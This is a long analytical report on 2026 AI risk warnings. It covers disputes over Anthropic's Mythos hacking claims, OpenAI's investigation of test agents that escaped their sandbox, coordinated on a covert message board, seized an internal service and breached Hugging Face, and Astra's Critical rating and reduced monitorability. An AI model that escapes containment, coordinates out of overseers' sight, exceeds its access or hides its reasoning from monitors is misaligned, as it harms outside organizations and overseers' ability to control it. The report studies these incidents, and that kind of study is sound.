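Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging app Signal, objects to the subject of the warnings more than to their accuracy. "The real danger is not in the future," she said, but in job losses, expanded surveillance and the concentration of power already under way, according to Daily Sabah. The linguist Emily Bender made the same objection in a BBC article, calling the warnings part of a "pattern of unsubstantiated claims of power" that draws attention away from environmental damage and exploited workers, as summarized in Tech Policy Lab's *AI companies distracting with fear-mongering, Faculty Associate says* (2026).

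Shannon Vallor, who holds a chair in the ethics of data and AI at the University of Edinburgh, argues that if companies portray their technology as almost supernatural in its danger, people feel powerless and conclude that only the companies can protect them. Her argument would hold even if every warning were accurate.

Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, has applied the objection to Anthropic's safety policy. She told reporters that the policy had focused since its first version on possible future catastrophes and neglected the harm that current models could do. The institute cited Claude's use in fraud schemes and in the theft of Mexican government data.

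The objection is somewhat weaker for Mythos. The April announcement concerned flaws in software already in use, and the Mexican theft is a small example of the same danger. A bank that fixed its systems because of Mythos would also be harder for today's criminals to rob.

The distraction could instead have happened within computer security. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior cybersecurity official at the FBI, told Reuters that "Our adversaries have gotten really good without AI" and that some ransomware attacks now take less than an hour. A firm that spent its 2026 security budget on exotic flaws that an AI might find may have neglected stolen passwords and missing backups. The British ministers seem to have anticipated this, since their open letter recommended the usual basic measures.

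The critics quoted here have not measured whether warnings about AI's future dangers reduce attention to its present harms. One could test this by counting articles and parliamentary questions about surveillance, data-centre pollution or AI-related job losses before and after a major warning. A fall would support Whittaker, but the number could also rise, because a frightened public might become more curious about everything AI companies do.

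The essay *Anticipatory AI Ethics* accepts that speculation can feed hype but defends looking ahead as far as present knowledge allows a reasonable understanding of what may happen. A warning about an existing model that has already found flaws easily meets that standard, while a predicted date for human extinction is much harder to defend.

### Evidence that outsiders could not check

The last argument is the most useful for deciding whether a warning deserves attention, because it can be tested with data. Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer, made it shortly after the April announcement. She noted that Anthropic had not compared Mythos Preview with existing automated security tools or given a false-positive rate, meaning how often the model reported a flaw that was not there. Withholding the model made both gaps harder to fill. In remarks reproduced by the AI Now Institute, she said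 the decision serves the company's "safety first" image while it "obscures experts' abilities to independently validate their claims". Henry Ajder, an AI adviser quoted alongside her, disagreed and thought the claims appeared substantial.

Anthropic had reported that outside security contractors reviewed 198 of the model's findings and agreed with its severity rating in 89% of cases. *Anthropic's Claude Mythos isn't a sentient super-hacker, it's a sales pitch*, on the website Tom's Hardware, objected that a claim of "thousands" of severe flaws rested on those 198 reviews. *The Boy That Cried Mythos*, on the security blog flyingpenguin, found no count of unknown flaws in the cybersecurity section of the 244-page system card. The figure of thousands came from the launch posts.

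If reviewers had drawn the sample of 198 at random, it would be large enough to estimate a rate with a margin of error of about four percentage points. But the security specialist Bruce Schneier objected in *Mythos and Cybersecurity* that the public had seen a "highlight reel", and that outsiders did not know how many mistakes the model had made before someone chose what to review. He added that independent researchers had found similar models that caught nearly every real bug but also invented plausible flaws in correct code.

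The selection can hide most of a model's errors. Suppose a model produces 10,000 reports, of which 2,000 describe real flaws, and a checking step discards 7,900 of the 8,000 false ones. Reviewers would see 2,000 real reports and 100 false ones, and would rate the model about 95% accurate. Someone who used the same model without the checking step would get four false reports for every real one. That would make it much less helpful to an attacker with little skill, and a nuisance to an overworked volunteer who maintains free software.

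The hashes that Anthropic published in April can prove that it had found a particular flaw by a certain date, because they let anyone confirm later that it had not altered its documents. They do not help here, because Anthropic chose which findings to hash, and failures produce no findings. Automated tests had missed the FFmpeg flaw five million times, which is the kind of comparison with existing tools that Khlaaf asked for, but it is only one comparison, and Anthropic chose it because it was striking.

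In *Is Claude Mythos "Terrifying" or Just Hype?*, Newport questioned how much had changed. He recalled that Anthropic had already credited an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, with finding more than 500 previously unknown exploitable flaws. On a well-known cybersecurity benchmark, Mythos Preview scored 83.1% and Opus 4.6 scored 66.6%, which he considered solid incremental progress. Marcus reached a similar view in *Three reasons to think that the Claude Mythos announcement from Anthropic was overblown*, though he added that the demonstration proved the need for better regulation and technical defences.

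The improvement can look larger when measured by failures. Opus 4.6 failed 33.4% of the tasks and Mythos Preview failed 16.9%, about half as many. Neither measure shows whether the tasks Mythos Preview still failed are the ones that matter to a real attacker.

Both writers made a stronger point about a browser test in which Mythos Preview attacked a version of Firefox without some of its usual protections, including the sandbox that limits the damage a hijacked page can do. Anthropic reported that the model built a fully working attack in 72% of attempts, but it relied heavily on two bugs that Firefox's makers had already fixed. When Anthropic removed those two bugs, the rate dropped to 4.4%. The company published both numbers, but most people heard only about the 72%.

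Newport's other evidence was weaker. He reported that eight small, cheap models had all found a flaw in the FreeBSD operating system that Anthropic had presented as an achievement of Mythos. A reader pointed out in the comments that the security company Aisle, which ran this experiment, had given the models the faulty code directly, often with a hint about what to look for. Aisle described the results as an upper limit on what those models would achieve in a fully automatic search. It also argued that a good search tool narrows the code down in the same way before a model examines it. The two sides disagree about which part of the work is difficult. Small models are nearly as dangerous as Mythos if the hard part is recognizing a flaw, but not if it is finding the right few lines among millions.

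Two months later, Anthropic argued that Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5 was minor because weaker models could do the same. Its critics had made a similar argument in April, but about different flaws, so Anthropic did not contradict itself.

### A simulated attack in 32 steps

The best outside evidence on Mythos comes from the UK's AI Security Institute, which had access to the model and no product to sell. Its testers built a simulated company network and asked the model to carry out a full 32-step attack on it. Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, as Airbus Protect (2026), the aircraft maker's security consultancy, also reported. The model succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts in April, and a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10 in May.

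With only ten attempts, the April model's true completion rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 7% to 65%. If the two versions had been equally capable, chance alone would have favoured the newer one by this much in nearly one comparison out of five. The Institute's finding that a model could complete the attack at all is therefore more certain than the apparent improvement between the two months.

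The test also helps explain how sensible people could call the same model both incremental and alarming. An attacker has to complete every step, so small gains in reliability multiply. If the steps were independent, a model that succeeded at each one 90% of the time would finish all 32 about 3% of the time. At 96% per step, it would finish about 27% of the time, which is close to the April result. A gain of six percentage points per step would therefore make a complete attack nearly eight times as likely. Real steps are not independent, since a model can go back and try again, but the tendency is the same. The difference between judging single steps and judging whole attacks may be part of why the British ministers wrote "substantially more capable" and Ofcom wrote "incrementally more capable" within a week of each other.

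The Institute's result addresses only part of Khlaaf's criticism. An independent body did examine the model, so her concern about validation was too sweeping, but the public still had to trust a second organization instead of checking for itself. A successful attack on a simulated network also doesn't measure the model's false-positive rate in finding bugs or show how it would fare against defenders who notice it and respond. Governor Bailey made the point about defenders to Parliament in July.

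### Sincere, useful and possibly wrong

In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander argues that the theories about corporate motives are plainly false. He writes that people outside the companies are just as worried, and cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, most of them academics. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly severe and permanent loss of control. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in 2023 to warn about the technology, and researchers have given up shares worth millions to do the same.

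Alexander's other argument is about timing. Dario Amodei took part in a long discussion of the danger from superintelligent machines in October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in the technology industry. In 2017 he said publicly that he hoped AI developers could be made to cooperate on safety.

Marcus and Alexander both observe that the same few people have been giving warnings for years. Marcus sees this as a routine practised since 2019, and Alexander sees it as conviction. Warnings given after 2019 fit both accounts, but a warning given in 2013, when Amodei had nothing to sell, fits only Alexander's. That warning is good evidence that Amodei is sincere, but poor evidence about flaws in Firefox or the Linux kernel, because a sincere person can overestimate a danger and a company's marketing staff write for their own reasons. The survey has the same limit,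 since it asked about extinction and not about software flaws.

In *Dear AI Companies*, Newport argues that if the companies believe their products could cause widespread harm, they ought to stop at once and try to stop everyone else, and if they don't believe it, they should not frighten people. Anthropic's answer is that the world may be less safe if one developer stops while others continue. Readers can reject that answer, which is convenient for a company that wants to keep working. But Newport's dilemma concerns whether the companies are acting ethically, not whether their warnings are true. If a tobacco company had admitted in 1950 that cigarettes cause cancer and gone on selling them, it would have behaved badly, but its warning would still have been true.

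Serazio grants that the risks can be real even if warnings help to sell shares. This follows from the Bayes calculation for risk labels in general. If a company would issue a warning whether or not its model were dangerous, the warning alone is almost no evidence either way. Readers need evidence that the company could not easily have produced for a harmless model, such as a patched flaw in OpenBSD or a result from the AI Security Institute. Anthropic offered more such evidence in April than OpenAI had in 2019.

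Some later events also supported the April warning. In May, Google caught criminals preparing to exploit a flaw they had discovered with AI. In June, Marcus wrote that "the world has not ended". This was correct but proved little, because Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview from the public to prevent harm. Five weeks after his post, in July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without authorization. Anthropic also disclosed break-ins by its own models that month.

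The July break-ins confirmed the ability Anthropic had warned about more than the harm it had predicted. Its warning was chiefly about criminals and hostile states using such a model, whereas the agents in July belonged to the developers and were supposed to be taking a test. Judged strictly, the April warning was right that AI can break into real systems, but its claim about severe damage to economies and national security remains open.

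### Does the suspicion of marketing lower trust?

Jones fears that repeated exaggeration leaves people unable to tell a real catastrophe from an approaching share sale. He writes that this weakens the response to dangers he considers serious, such as AI-built bioweapons. This is a form of the cry-wolf effect in which people discount warnings because they suspect a commercial motive, rather than because earlier alarms were false.

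Olson suggests that the warnings instead build trust, at least for a while, because a company that volunteers the dangers of its product would look honest. She cites research going back to the 1940s which found that speakers are more persuasive, especially to educated or sceptical people, when they admit the weaknesses in their own case.

Neither writer cites a survey or experiment on AI companies' warnings, nor do Marcus's two posts, so both predictions are guesses as they stand. The old persuasion studies are only a loose guide, because admitting a product's flaw is different from claiming that the product is powerful enough to be dangerous.

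An experiment could separate the two effects. Researchers could show one group a company's warning, a second group the same warning with a note that the company is about to sell shares, and a third group the warning with an independent test result. A month later all three would receive a second warning, and the researchers would record who opened the evidence, who asked for more and who ignored it. They would need to measure trust separately from these responses, because in the road-salting experiment the students trusted one adviser most but followed its advice least.

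## Inside a developer: the alerts at OpenAI before the Hugging Face breach

OpenAI's staff saw several warning signs before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The agents were supposed to be taking a hacking test inside a closed environment. In May, a team noticed agents reaching the internet without permission. In June, on-call staff looked into an alert and let the test continue. In early July, engineers repaired a system that agents had taken over, and testing resumed.

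Most of what outsiders know about these decisions comes from the *OpenAI – Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), which OpenAI published on 26 August.

### What staff saw and decided

The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn flaws in software into working attacks. OpenAI ran it with the usual safeguards off. The agents were not supposed to reach the internet or one another, but they all downloaded software packages from one internal service, Artifactory. From May onwards, agents in training and testing left notes there for other agents, and the notes grew into a message board.

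| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they decided |
|---|---|---|
| About 26 May | An internal team observed an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet against the rules | No decision reported |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool detected a search for open entry points on the internal network; responders traced it to ExploitGym agents and found that they were using a message board | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required |
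| 5 July | After Artifactory crashed late on 4 July, responders found that someone had gained administrator-level control of it | Took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials and began rebuilding it |
| 7 July | No new signal reported | Resumed cybersecurity tests |
| 17 July | Hugging Face had disclosed a break-in the day before | Asked Hugging Face, as its customer, whether OpenAI's data was affected |
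| 19 July | A monitoring tool detected unusual activity in OpenAI's own systems | Investigated, then stopped the active ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | Responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Contacted Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym from running at all |

The agents attacked Hugging Face from 11 to 13 July, about six and a half weeks after the first observation and two weeks after the June alert.

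The responders on 27 June correctly identified the test and saw that its agents were communicating. But agents had given themselves administrator access to Artifactory the previous evening, and OpenAI reports finding the unauthorized account only on 5 July. By then the agents' heavy activity had crashed the service, and the crash prompted a response that the alert had not.

That response was much stronger. Engineers closed the routes they knew about, removed a password the agents had shared, and reported the flaw to Artifactory's maker. But according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and handling incidents did not know about the message board or what it meant, although responders had described it eight days earlier. The rebuild erased the board, which OpenAI called a side effect in its online account.

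The repairs held for about 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online. On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through the service failed, but just after midnight on 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Later that day they had a new message board.

The Next Web's headline, *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, makes a stronger claim than the technical report, in which OpenAI conceded that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". Stopping one run on 27 June would probably not have prevented the breach, because the attackers came from runs that OpenAI launched from 7 July onward. Keeping the tests off until engineers had rebuilt the isolation around them would have prevented this attack.

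A halt in May might have mattered more, because OpenAI trained the model that led the attack during the weeks when the message board and the internet access were available. That model was a research prototype the company did not intend to release. OpenAI later found that agents had learned in training to use improvised channels and had sometimes been rewarded for it. The decision to carry on therefore also affected how the next model behaved.

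OpenAI learned of the break-in from the victim, Hugging Face. Staff connected it to another alert, about OpenAI's own systems, only after a comparison of stolen credentials. Fortune (2026) stressed that OpenAI's monitoring had not alerted the researchers running the test.

### Who has checked this account

Outsiders learned of the warning signs in stages. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July. Axios' *OpenAI says its AI agents breached its own systems before Hugging Face* (2026) reported that in early August, OpenAI researchers told the Black Hat security conference that agents had broken into the company's own testing infrastructure weeks before. The technical report, published 36 days after the first disclosure, added that staff had seen signs of trouble in May and June and had let a test continue. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) led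 with this finding.

No independent review of the staff's decisions is known to have been published. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) covers the agents. The three researchers, from the AI safety groups METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. OpenAI set the period they could study and could redact non-public information. The May incidents and the company's own investigation were outside their scope, and they did not see the technical report before it came out. The security firm CrowdStrike validated key findings for OpenAI, but it was working for the company's lawyers.

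The breach led to inquiries, including a subpoena from Alabama's attorney general and a letter from the Office of Senator Blumenthal (2026), so officials may eventually get the kind of access that the Rogers Commission had at NASA. Until then, the advice of 27 June is known only from one sentence, which does not give the reasons for it.

### Had the danger become normal?

Normalization of deviance needs more than a missed warning. The table compares the sequence Vaughan found at NASA with the public record on OpenAI.

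| At NASA | At OpenAI, May to July 2026 |
|---|---|
| Inspectors found damage the design did not allow for | Similar: agents reached the internet and one another, which the test was built to prevent |
| Officials acknowledged the danger and had engineers review it | Partly: responders reviewed the June alert, but leaders did not know about the message board |
| Engineers explained the damage and estimated how bad it could get | Partly: responders found the cause, but OpenAI has published no estimate of the possible harm |
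| Officials formally accepted the risk | No: on-call staff gave advice about one run, and engineers made repairs in July |
| The accepted damage became the baseline for the next review | No evidence |

The last two rows are strong evidence against the theory. NASA's managers repeatedly signed waivers, and each review started from the damage they had accepted before. At OpenAI, the people who investigated the crash seem to have started without the earlier findings. NASA also accepted burned seals for more than four years, whereas the public record for OpenAI covers about six weeks and one explicit decision to continue.

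Some evidence points the other way. An anonymous OpenAI employee told TIME, as quoted by The Decoder, that "Models have broken out of sandboxes before, and we always try to patch them." A sandbox is the closed environment where a test runs. The employee added that nobody could patch everything a creative AI might do. In the technical report, OpenAI called cheating by models a long-standing, field-wide problem and wrote that it had patched the vast majority of the tricks it had observed.

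People who often see models cheat, and usually fix it, could come to see an escape as one more thing to fix, as NASA did with falling foam. The response of 5 and 6 July fits this pattern best, because engineers fixed the service and the tests resumed without a wider review of whether the agents could be contained. But one employee's remark can't show how common the attitude was, and engineers who patch a flaw within a day are at least treating it as a fault.

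### Why the test kept running

OpenAI says that some staff had seen the message board, but that the leaders who could have judged its significance had not heard of it. This explanation resembles what Vaughan called structural secrecy, and the dates support it. The team that noticed the internet access in May, the responders in June and the engineers in July each knew part of what was happening. OpenAI has not explained why nobody combined what they knew. Its explanation is also convenient for senior managers, because it places the failure below them.

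Pressure to release products is another possible explanation. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, argued in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that competition gives companies little incentive to impose safety controls on their own. Tests resumed within two days of the discovery that agents had taken over an internal service, which looks hasty. But the model behind most of the attack was not going on sale, so no launch depended directly on its score. The other model in the tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, was a commercial product. No published document links the June advice to a deadline.

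The volume of work may have mattered more than the timing. According to The Decoder, four people familiar with OpenAI's training told Reuters that the company often ran several tests at once and that staff sometimes struggled to keep up with the data. Nobody monitored these tests by default. The July runs alone involved tens of thousands of agents. With that much activity, an on-call engineer sees only a small sample and has to decide quickly.

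Another possibility is that nobody understood what the behaviour implied. OpenAI described the breach as the first known case of a group of automated agents attacking without authorization, so the responders had no precedent. A search for open entry points would be alarming in an accounting department, but it is expected in a hacking test. OpenAI also noted that such behaviour did not fit neatly into its categories of safety and security incidents. A security engineer might see a compromised service to clean up, while a specialist in AI behaviour might see agents cooperating when they should have been working alone.

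Novelty is a better excuse for failing to foresee the attack on Hugging Face than for deciding to continue. On 27 June the responders knew that the agents were not isolated as intended. They could have recognized this as a design failure without knowing what would follow, just as NASA's engineers could see that an O-ring had burned.

Even with perfect information, someone who counted only OpenAI's losses could have thought it reasonable to continue. Suppose that pausing a test loses one day of work and a breach would lose the company 100 days. Pausing is then worthwhile only if the chance of a breach is above 1%, so an on-call engineer who put the chance at 0.5% would let the test run. If the breach would also lose an outside company 100 days, the threshold drops to 0.5%. The person on call sees the lost day of work at once, while most of the harm from a breach would fall on somebody else.

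### Thirty minutes to rule out danger

OpenAI has since reversed the burden of proof. Monitors now read the written reasoning and actions of its most advanced models during training and testing, and the most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams cannot conclusively show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June the test went on because nobody had shown that it needed to stop. Thiokol's engineers faced the same burden the night before Challenger's launch, when they were expected to prove that launching was unsafe.

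OpenAI claims that this monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. The claim is plausible, but the company tested its monitors on an incident it already understood, and it wrote in the same report that hindsight had improved its ability to spot this kind of behaviour. A fairer test would use incidents that the monitors' designers had not seen.

The new rule could itself cause habituation. OpenAI wants monitors on every task in which a model uses tools, which will produce many more alerts. If one serious alert in a hundred is real, staff will pause 99 harmless experiments for each dangerous one, and researchers will complain about the delays. Under the rule, staff could shorten the delays by declaring alerts false a little sooner each time. OpenAI could watch for this by recording how long staff take to dismiss an alert and having someone else recheck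 a random sample of dismissals. It is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page, which would leave less to staff discretion.

### Security alerts and risk labels

The June alert was a private notice about what some agents were doing at that moment, and someone had to act on it quickly. Neither it nor the other signals were designations, which are public judgements that a company may spend weeks preparing. OpenAI has issued perhaps a dozen elevated labels, while a security team may handle more alerts than that in a week.

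The case shows that a developer's staff can notice a real danger signal, investigate it and still respond too weakly. It can't show whether OpenAI's staff, or anyone else, pay less attention to a tenth High label than to the first. It also can't show whether responders had grown used to alerts, because OpenAI has not published how many they received or how they treated earlier ones.

The case also shows how little a label helps the people handling an incident. OpenAI had treated a model as High in cybersecurity since February, formally acknowledging that its models might be capable of serious attacks. The technical report doesn't connect the June advice to that judgement. A label that triggers filters for customers won't help an engineer responding to an alert at night unless it also triggers a rule about tests, such as a lower threshold for stopping them.

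Four days after OpenAI's disclosure of the breach, Nolan (2026) reported in Fortune that AI safety experts thought the models might have reached one of the company's most dangerous risk categories. If the experts were right, the agents demonstrated the ability in the real world before OpenAI had labeled it.

### Employees who raised concerns

Other accounts suggest that staff were less complacent than the June decision implies. The New York Times reported on 29 September that two employees had warned executives about poor monitoring of tests. If those warnings came before the breach, OpenAI's explanation is incomplete, because its leaders would have known that they were likely to miss something like the message board, even if they did not know about the board itself.

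A Reuters investigation in November, which NDTV carried as *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, found a longer history of warnings. Five people said staff had raised security concerns with top leaders and the board since before ChatGPT's launch in late 2022. Some employees concluded that managers cared more about keeping pace with Google and Anthropic than about security. Will DePue, a researcher who had left in April, wrote that with competition so tense, AI leaders "can't sacrifice velocity for security".

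Most of these warnings were about spies and thieves rather than runaway agents. In 2023, the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote a memo about how easily China could infiltrate the company. In a complaint that bears directly on the July breach, three people told Reuters that OpenAI had not regularly reviewed the security of its internal tools, including its test sandboxes, and that employees often modified those tools without checking whether the changes had created a vulnerability.

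OpenAI replied that it was among the most targeted organizations in the world, invested heavily in security and now reviewed its internal tools regularly. According to Reuters' sources, the company moved a quarter of its production engineers to security work in August. That was a large shift, but it came after the breach and after years of warnings.

Some staff took what they knew to journalists. In September, OpenAI confirmed that another swarm of its agents had hijacked a German wiki earlier in the year, but only after Reuters reported it. Nolan (2026) wrote in Fortune that unnamed employees had admitted knowing about the swarm for weeks.

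The most visible sign of concern is "Pacing the Frontier", a July 2026 letter that more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed. People who no longer noticed danger would not have signed it. The letter is weaker evidence that they pay attention to particular warnings, because a person can worry about the speed of the whole industry and still dismiss an alert on a busy night. Signing a letter is also much easier than confronting a manager over one test.

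Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, gave up more when he resigned in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. NDTV reported at the time that he left before his equity had vested, so he lost money that a less worried person would probably have stayed to collect. His resignation is strong evidence that he was sincere, but little evidence of how colleagues who stayed were handling alerts.

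The letter and the resignation are about where AI is heading, whereas responding to the June alert required someone to worry about one test on one night and have the authority to stop it. OpenAI promises its employees that it will investigate violations they report, but a reporting channel works best for people who already believe something is wrong, and the responders on 27 June apparently did not.

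### The breaches Anthropic found afterwards

Anthropic had a different failure. At the end of July, nine days after OpenAI's disclosure, it announced that its models had broken into three outside organizations during tests, the earliest in April. Anthropic said all three breaches involved the same mistake by Irregular, a contractor that helps run such tests, the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Meta also described an error by Irregular in a breach by its own model. Irregular had wrongly allowed Meta's model to reach the internet, and the model, told to hack a fictitious company, broke into a real one whose website used the same name. Irregular's spokesperson said the company has since fixed the problems and is developing new standards for safe testing.

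Staff at OpenAI misjudged an alert that a tool had raised. At Anthropic, no alert is known to have reached anyone before July, so nobody had the chance to accept the danger or get used to it. That points to poor monitoring and too much trust in a contractor's setup. Anthropic's failure may be more worrying, because OpenAI could improve its response by changing a rule about alerts, but such a change wouldn't help a company that receives no alerts.

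Axios noted that Anthropic and Meta reported their own breaches in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack. The timing suggests, but does not prove, that OpenAI's disclosure prompted them to check their tests. If it did, one severe event renewed attention at companies that had overlooked the same danger for months.

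## GPT-6 Astra: the first "Critical" designation and the investigations of autumn 2026

On the night of 6 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out Critical cybersecurity capability in Astra, a model still in development, and it announced this the next day. The first press report, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), noted that the company was pausing internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. OpenAI had published its High labels for ChatGPT agent, GPT-5 and GPT-5.3-Codex on the days they launched, but the Astra warning came almost four weeks before launch and changed how the company built the model.

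The designation also came soon after the Hugging Face breach, so it is hard to tell which of the two people were responding to. OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach on 21 July, 17 days before the warning about Astra and 42 days before the designation. In its August post on pacing development, OpenAI gave the breach and the Astra results as separate reasons for urgency, and it has maintained that Astra had no part in the breach. But the two have some connection. According to Axios, on 19 July an internal model from the same family as Astra found signing keys that other agents had left behind and used them to create an administrator credential.

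### The evidence for "Critical"

OpenAI based the designation of 1 September mainly on attacks that experts had watched Astra build. In one, opening a web page let its code escape the browser's sandbox and run commands on the computer. In another, Astra combined several unknown flaws in an operating system to give an ordinary user account complete control.

Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the test material during training, so it built a second test from 20 serious, recently disclosed flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra got its own code to run far more often than GPT-5.6 Sol did, and wrote much less text. It also found and exploited two previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI was reporting to the software's maintainers.

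This is much better evidence than the company offered for its 2025 biology labels. Once the maintainers publish their fixes, outsiders will be able to confirm that at least two of the flaws were real. The evidence still falls short of the threshold, which requires attacks on "many" hardened critical systems or novel attacks carried out from a high-level goal alone. The expert examples OpenAI described involve one browser and one operating system. Another developer might have waited for more evidence, although a company that rates its model too severely mostly hurts its own sales.

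The case for releasing Astra anyway rested on its safeguards. When testers tried to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the time, against 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, so it complied about a fifth as often. Without other safeguards, an attacker who made ten independent attempts would still succeed at least once nearly 60% of the time against Astra, and almost always against Sol. OpenAI also used classifiers to block misuse, and it had expanded the information its monitoring could consider for accounts it judged risky.

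OpenAI also tested whether a model would attack other systems instead of doing its task. It took the hardest tasks from ExploitGym, the hacking test behind the July breach, and placed decoys in the surrounding systems. GPT-5.6 Sol, without its production safeguards, attacked the decoys in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did.

It is easy to read too much into a score of zero. If Astra had taken 100 such tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3%. Six days after the launch, OpenAI amended the alignment section of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) to clarify how the decoy test related to Astra's training and to the breach. It added that observing no failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings. The correction was fair, but it came after customers had the model and the press had covered the launch.

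### What OpenAI held back, and from whom

OpenAI released Astra with one of its abilities restricted, whereas Anthropic had kept Claude Mythos Preview from the public. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) compared the two and added that the Pentagon had affirmed its ban on Mythos that same day.

| Who | What they could use | When |
|---|---|---|
| A small group of testers | Astra for advanced cybersecurity work | At launch |
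| Security professionals in a programme called Daybreak Blue | Astra for advanced defensive work | After the testers |
| A limited set of organizations in the Daybreak Access programme | Astra | 3 September |
| Paying ChatGPT users and software developers | Astra with its standard safeguards | "In the coming days" |
| Accounts that OpenAI judged to be higher risk | Astra, but refusing a wider range of security requests | As for other accounts |

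OpenAI conceded to reporters that the limits would also prevent agencies and businesses from doing some legitimate work on their own security weaknesses, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026). The monitoring might also flag ordinary customers' harmless work as an attack and pause it, even if the work had nothing to do with security. ChatGPT users might have to review the flagged action before going on. For developers who connected to Astra through their own software, the task would stop.

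An interrupted task gets a customer's attention in a way that a label in a system card does not. But if most interruptions are mistakes, customers will learn to approve flagged actions without reading them, as the residents of Carnation learned to ignore their siren.

### Two days in the headlines

Reporters handled the August statement carefully. Three days later, Help Net Security's headline, *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), included the word "potential", which some 2025 coverage of biology labels would have dropped. Another article from that day, which Rep. Ted Lieu's office posted as *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), presented the possible Critical rating as one of several alarming developments. Meta had just disclosed its own break-in, and the UK AI Security Institute had reported that Mythos created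 fake identities online to pressure people into approving malicious code.

The designation made headlines on 1 September. The trade publication SecurityWeek ran *OpenAI's Astra Becomes First Model to Cross Critical Cybersecurity Threshold*, and Axios put the rating in its second paragraph, with quotations from a briefing by OpenAI's researchers. Two days later, the coverage had shifted to artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loosely defined point at which AI matches people at most kinds of work. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, ended the launch briefing with "Welcome to the AGI era". Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) and Fortune (2026) gave that claim prominence, and Axios put the Critical rating in its background section.

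Habituation is a poor explanation for this, since no reader had seen a Critical label before. OpenAI gave reporters a safety briefing on Tuesday and a much bigger story on Thursday. Anthropic, Google and Meta also announced updates to their leading models that week. Even a label of the highest tier competes for attention with the product it is attached to, and the developer decides which to talk about on launch day.

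In the Axios launch story, OpenAI also acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessors, an admission that proved to matter more in Washington. In tests of whether a model could evade oversight, Astra's chain of thought, the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read, gave the monitors less information. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, told reporters that the company would need to strengthen its monitoring. OpenAI called the change serious, but its Preparedness Framework has no tier for a decline in how well a model can be monitored.

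### Who responded to the rating itself

The clearest official response came from Thailand. On 4 September the country's computer emergency team, ThaiCERT, published *Preparing for Impact* (2026), which told technology organizations and security administrators to prepare for changes in AI-driven attacks. The notice was about the Critical rating and cited the finding behind it as the reason to prepare. A designation is supposed to prompt this kind of response, although such a notice places no requirements on OpenAI.

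The Trump administration reviewed Astra before its release, as Sam Altman confirmed in Axios' *Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances* (2026). He stressed that the process, which follows from the executive order of 2 June, was voluntary: "But we of course did it." OpenAI had promised in its August announcement to have government agencies test Astra, so the review may be the most substantial response to the warning.

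The White House does not plan to publish its framework for these reviews, so outsiders can't tell whether officials reviewed Astra because of OpenAI's rating or would have reviewed any leading model. They also can't tell what officials would have done if they had disliked the results.

Five Democratic senators had complained about this secrecy a month earlier, on 3 August, when they asked the administration to explain its policy on limiting access to advanced models. According to MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they cited the export controls on Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's decision to limit access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration. They feared that customers who could lose a model without warning would turn to Chinese ones. According to Senator Mark Warner's office (2026), they also called the Hugging Face breach a "dramatic example"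 of the risks. They wanted a process set out in law.

### What set off each investigation

The table lists the main official actions from the summer to the end of 2026. It does not include every letter, because several attorneys general and members of Congress wrote to OpenAI more than once.

| Date (2026) | Who acted | What they did | What set it off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before 21 July | Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | Began an inquiry into AI developers | Neither Astra nor OpenAI's disclosure, which both came later |
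| July | Representatives Lieu and Moran | Proposed the AI Kill Switch Act | The breach |
| 3 August | Representatives Ogles and Ramirez | Requested a briefing from OpenAI | The breach |
| 10 August | Representative Casar and 28 other members | Demanded more information, including logs | The breach |
| About 24 August | Alabama's attorney general | Served a subpoena | The breach |
| 2 September | Representative Casar | Called OpenAI's answer insufficient | The breach |
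| 4 September | Thailand's computer emergency team | Warned technology organizations | The Critical designation |
| 9 September | Senator Blumenthal | Sent seven questions, due 24 September | The breach, and Astra being harder to monitor |
| 9 September | Senator Hawley | Opened an investigation, with answers due 1 October | The breach, and researchers' warnings |
| 10 September | Senator Van Hollen | Demanded an explanation, due 17 September | Astra's monitoring and hacking abilities, and the breach |
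| September | California's attorney general | Announced an investigation and served a subpoena | The breach |
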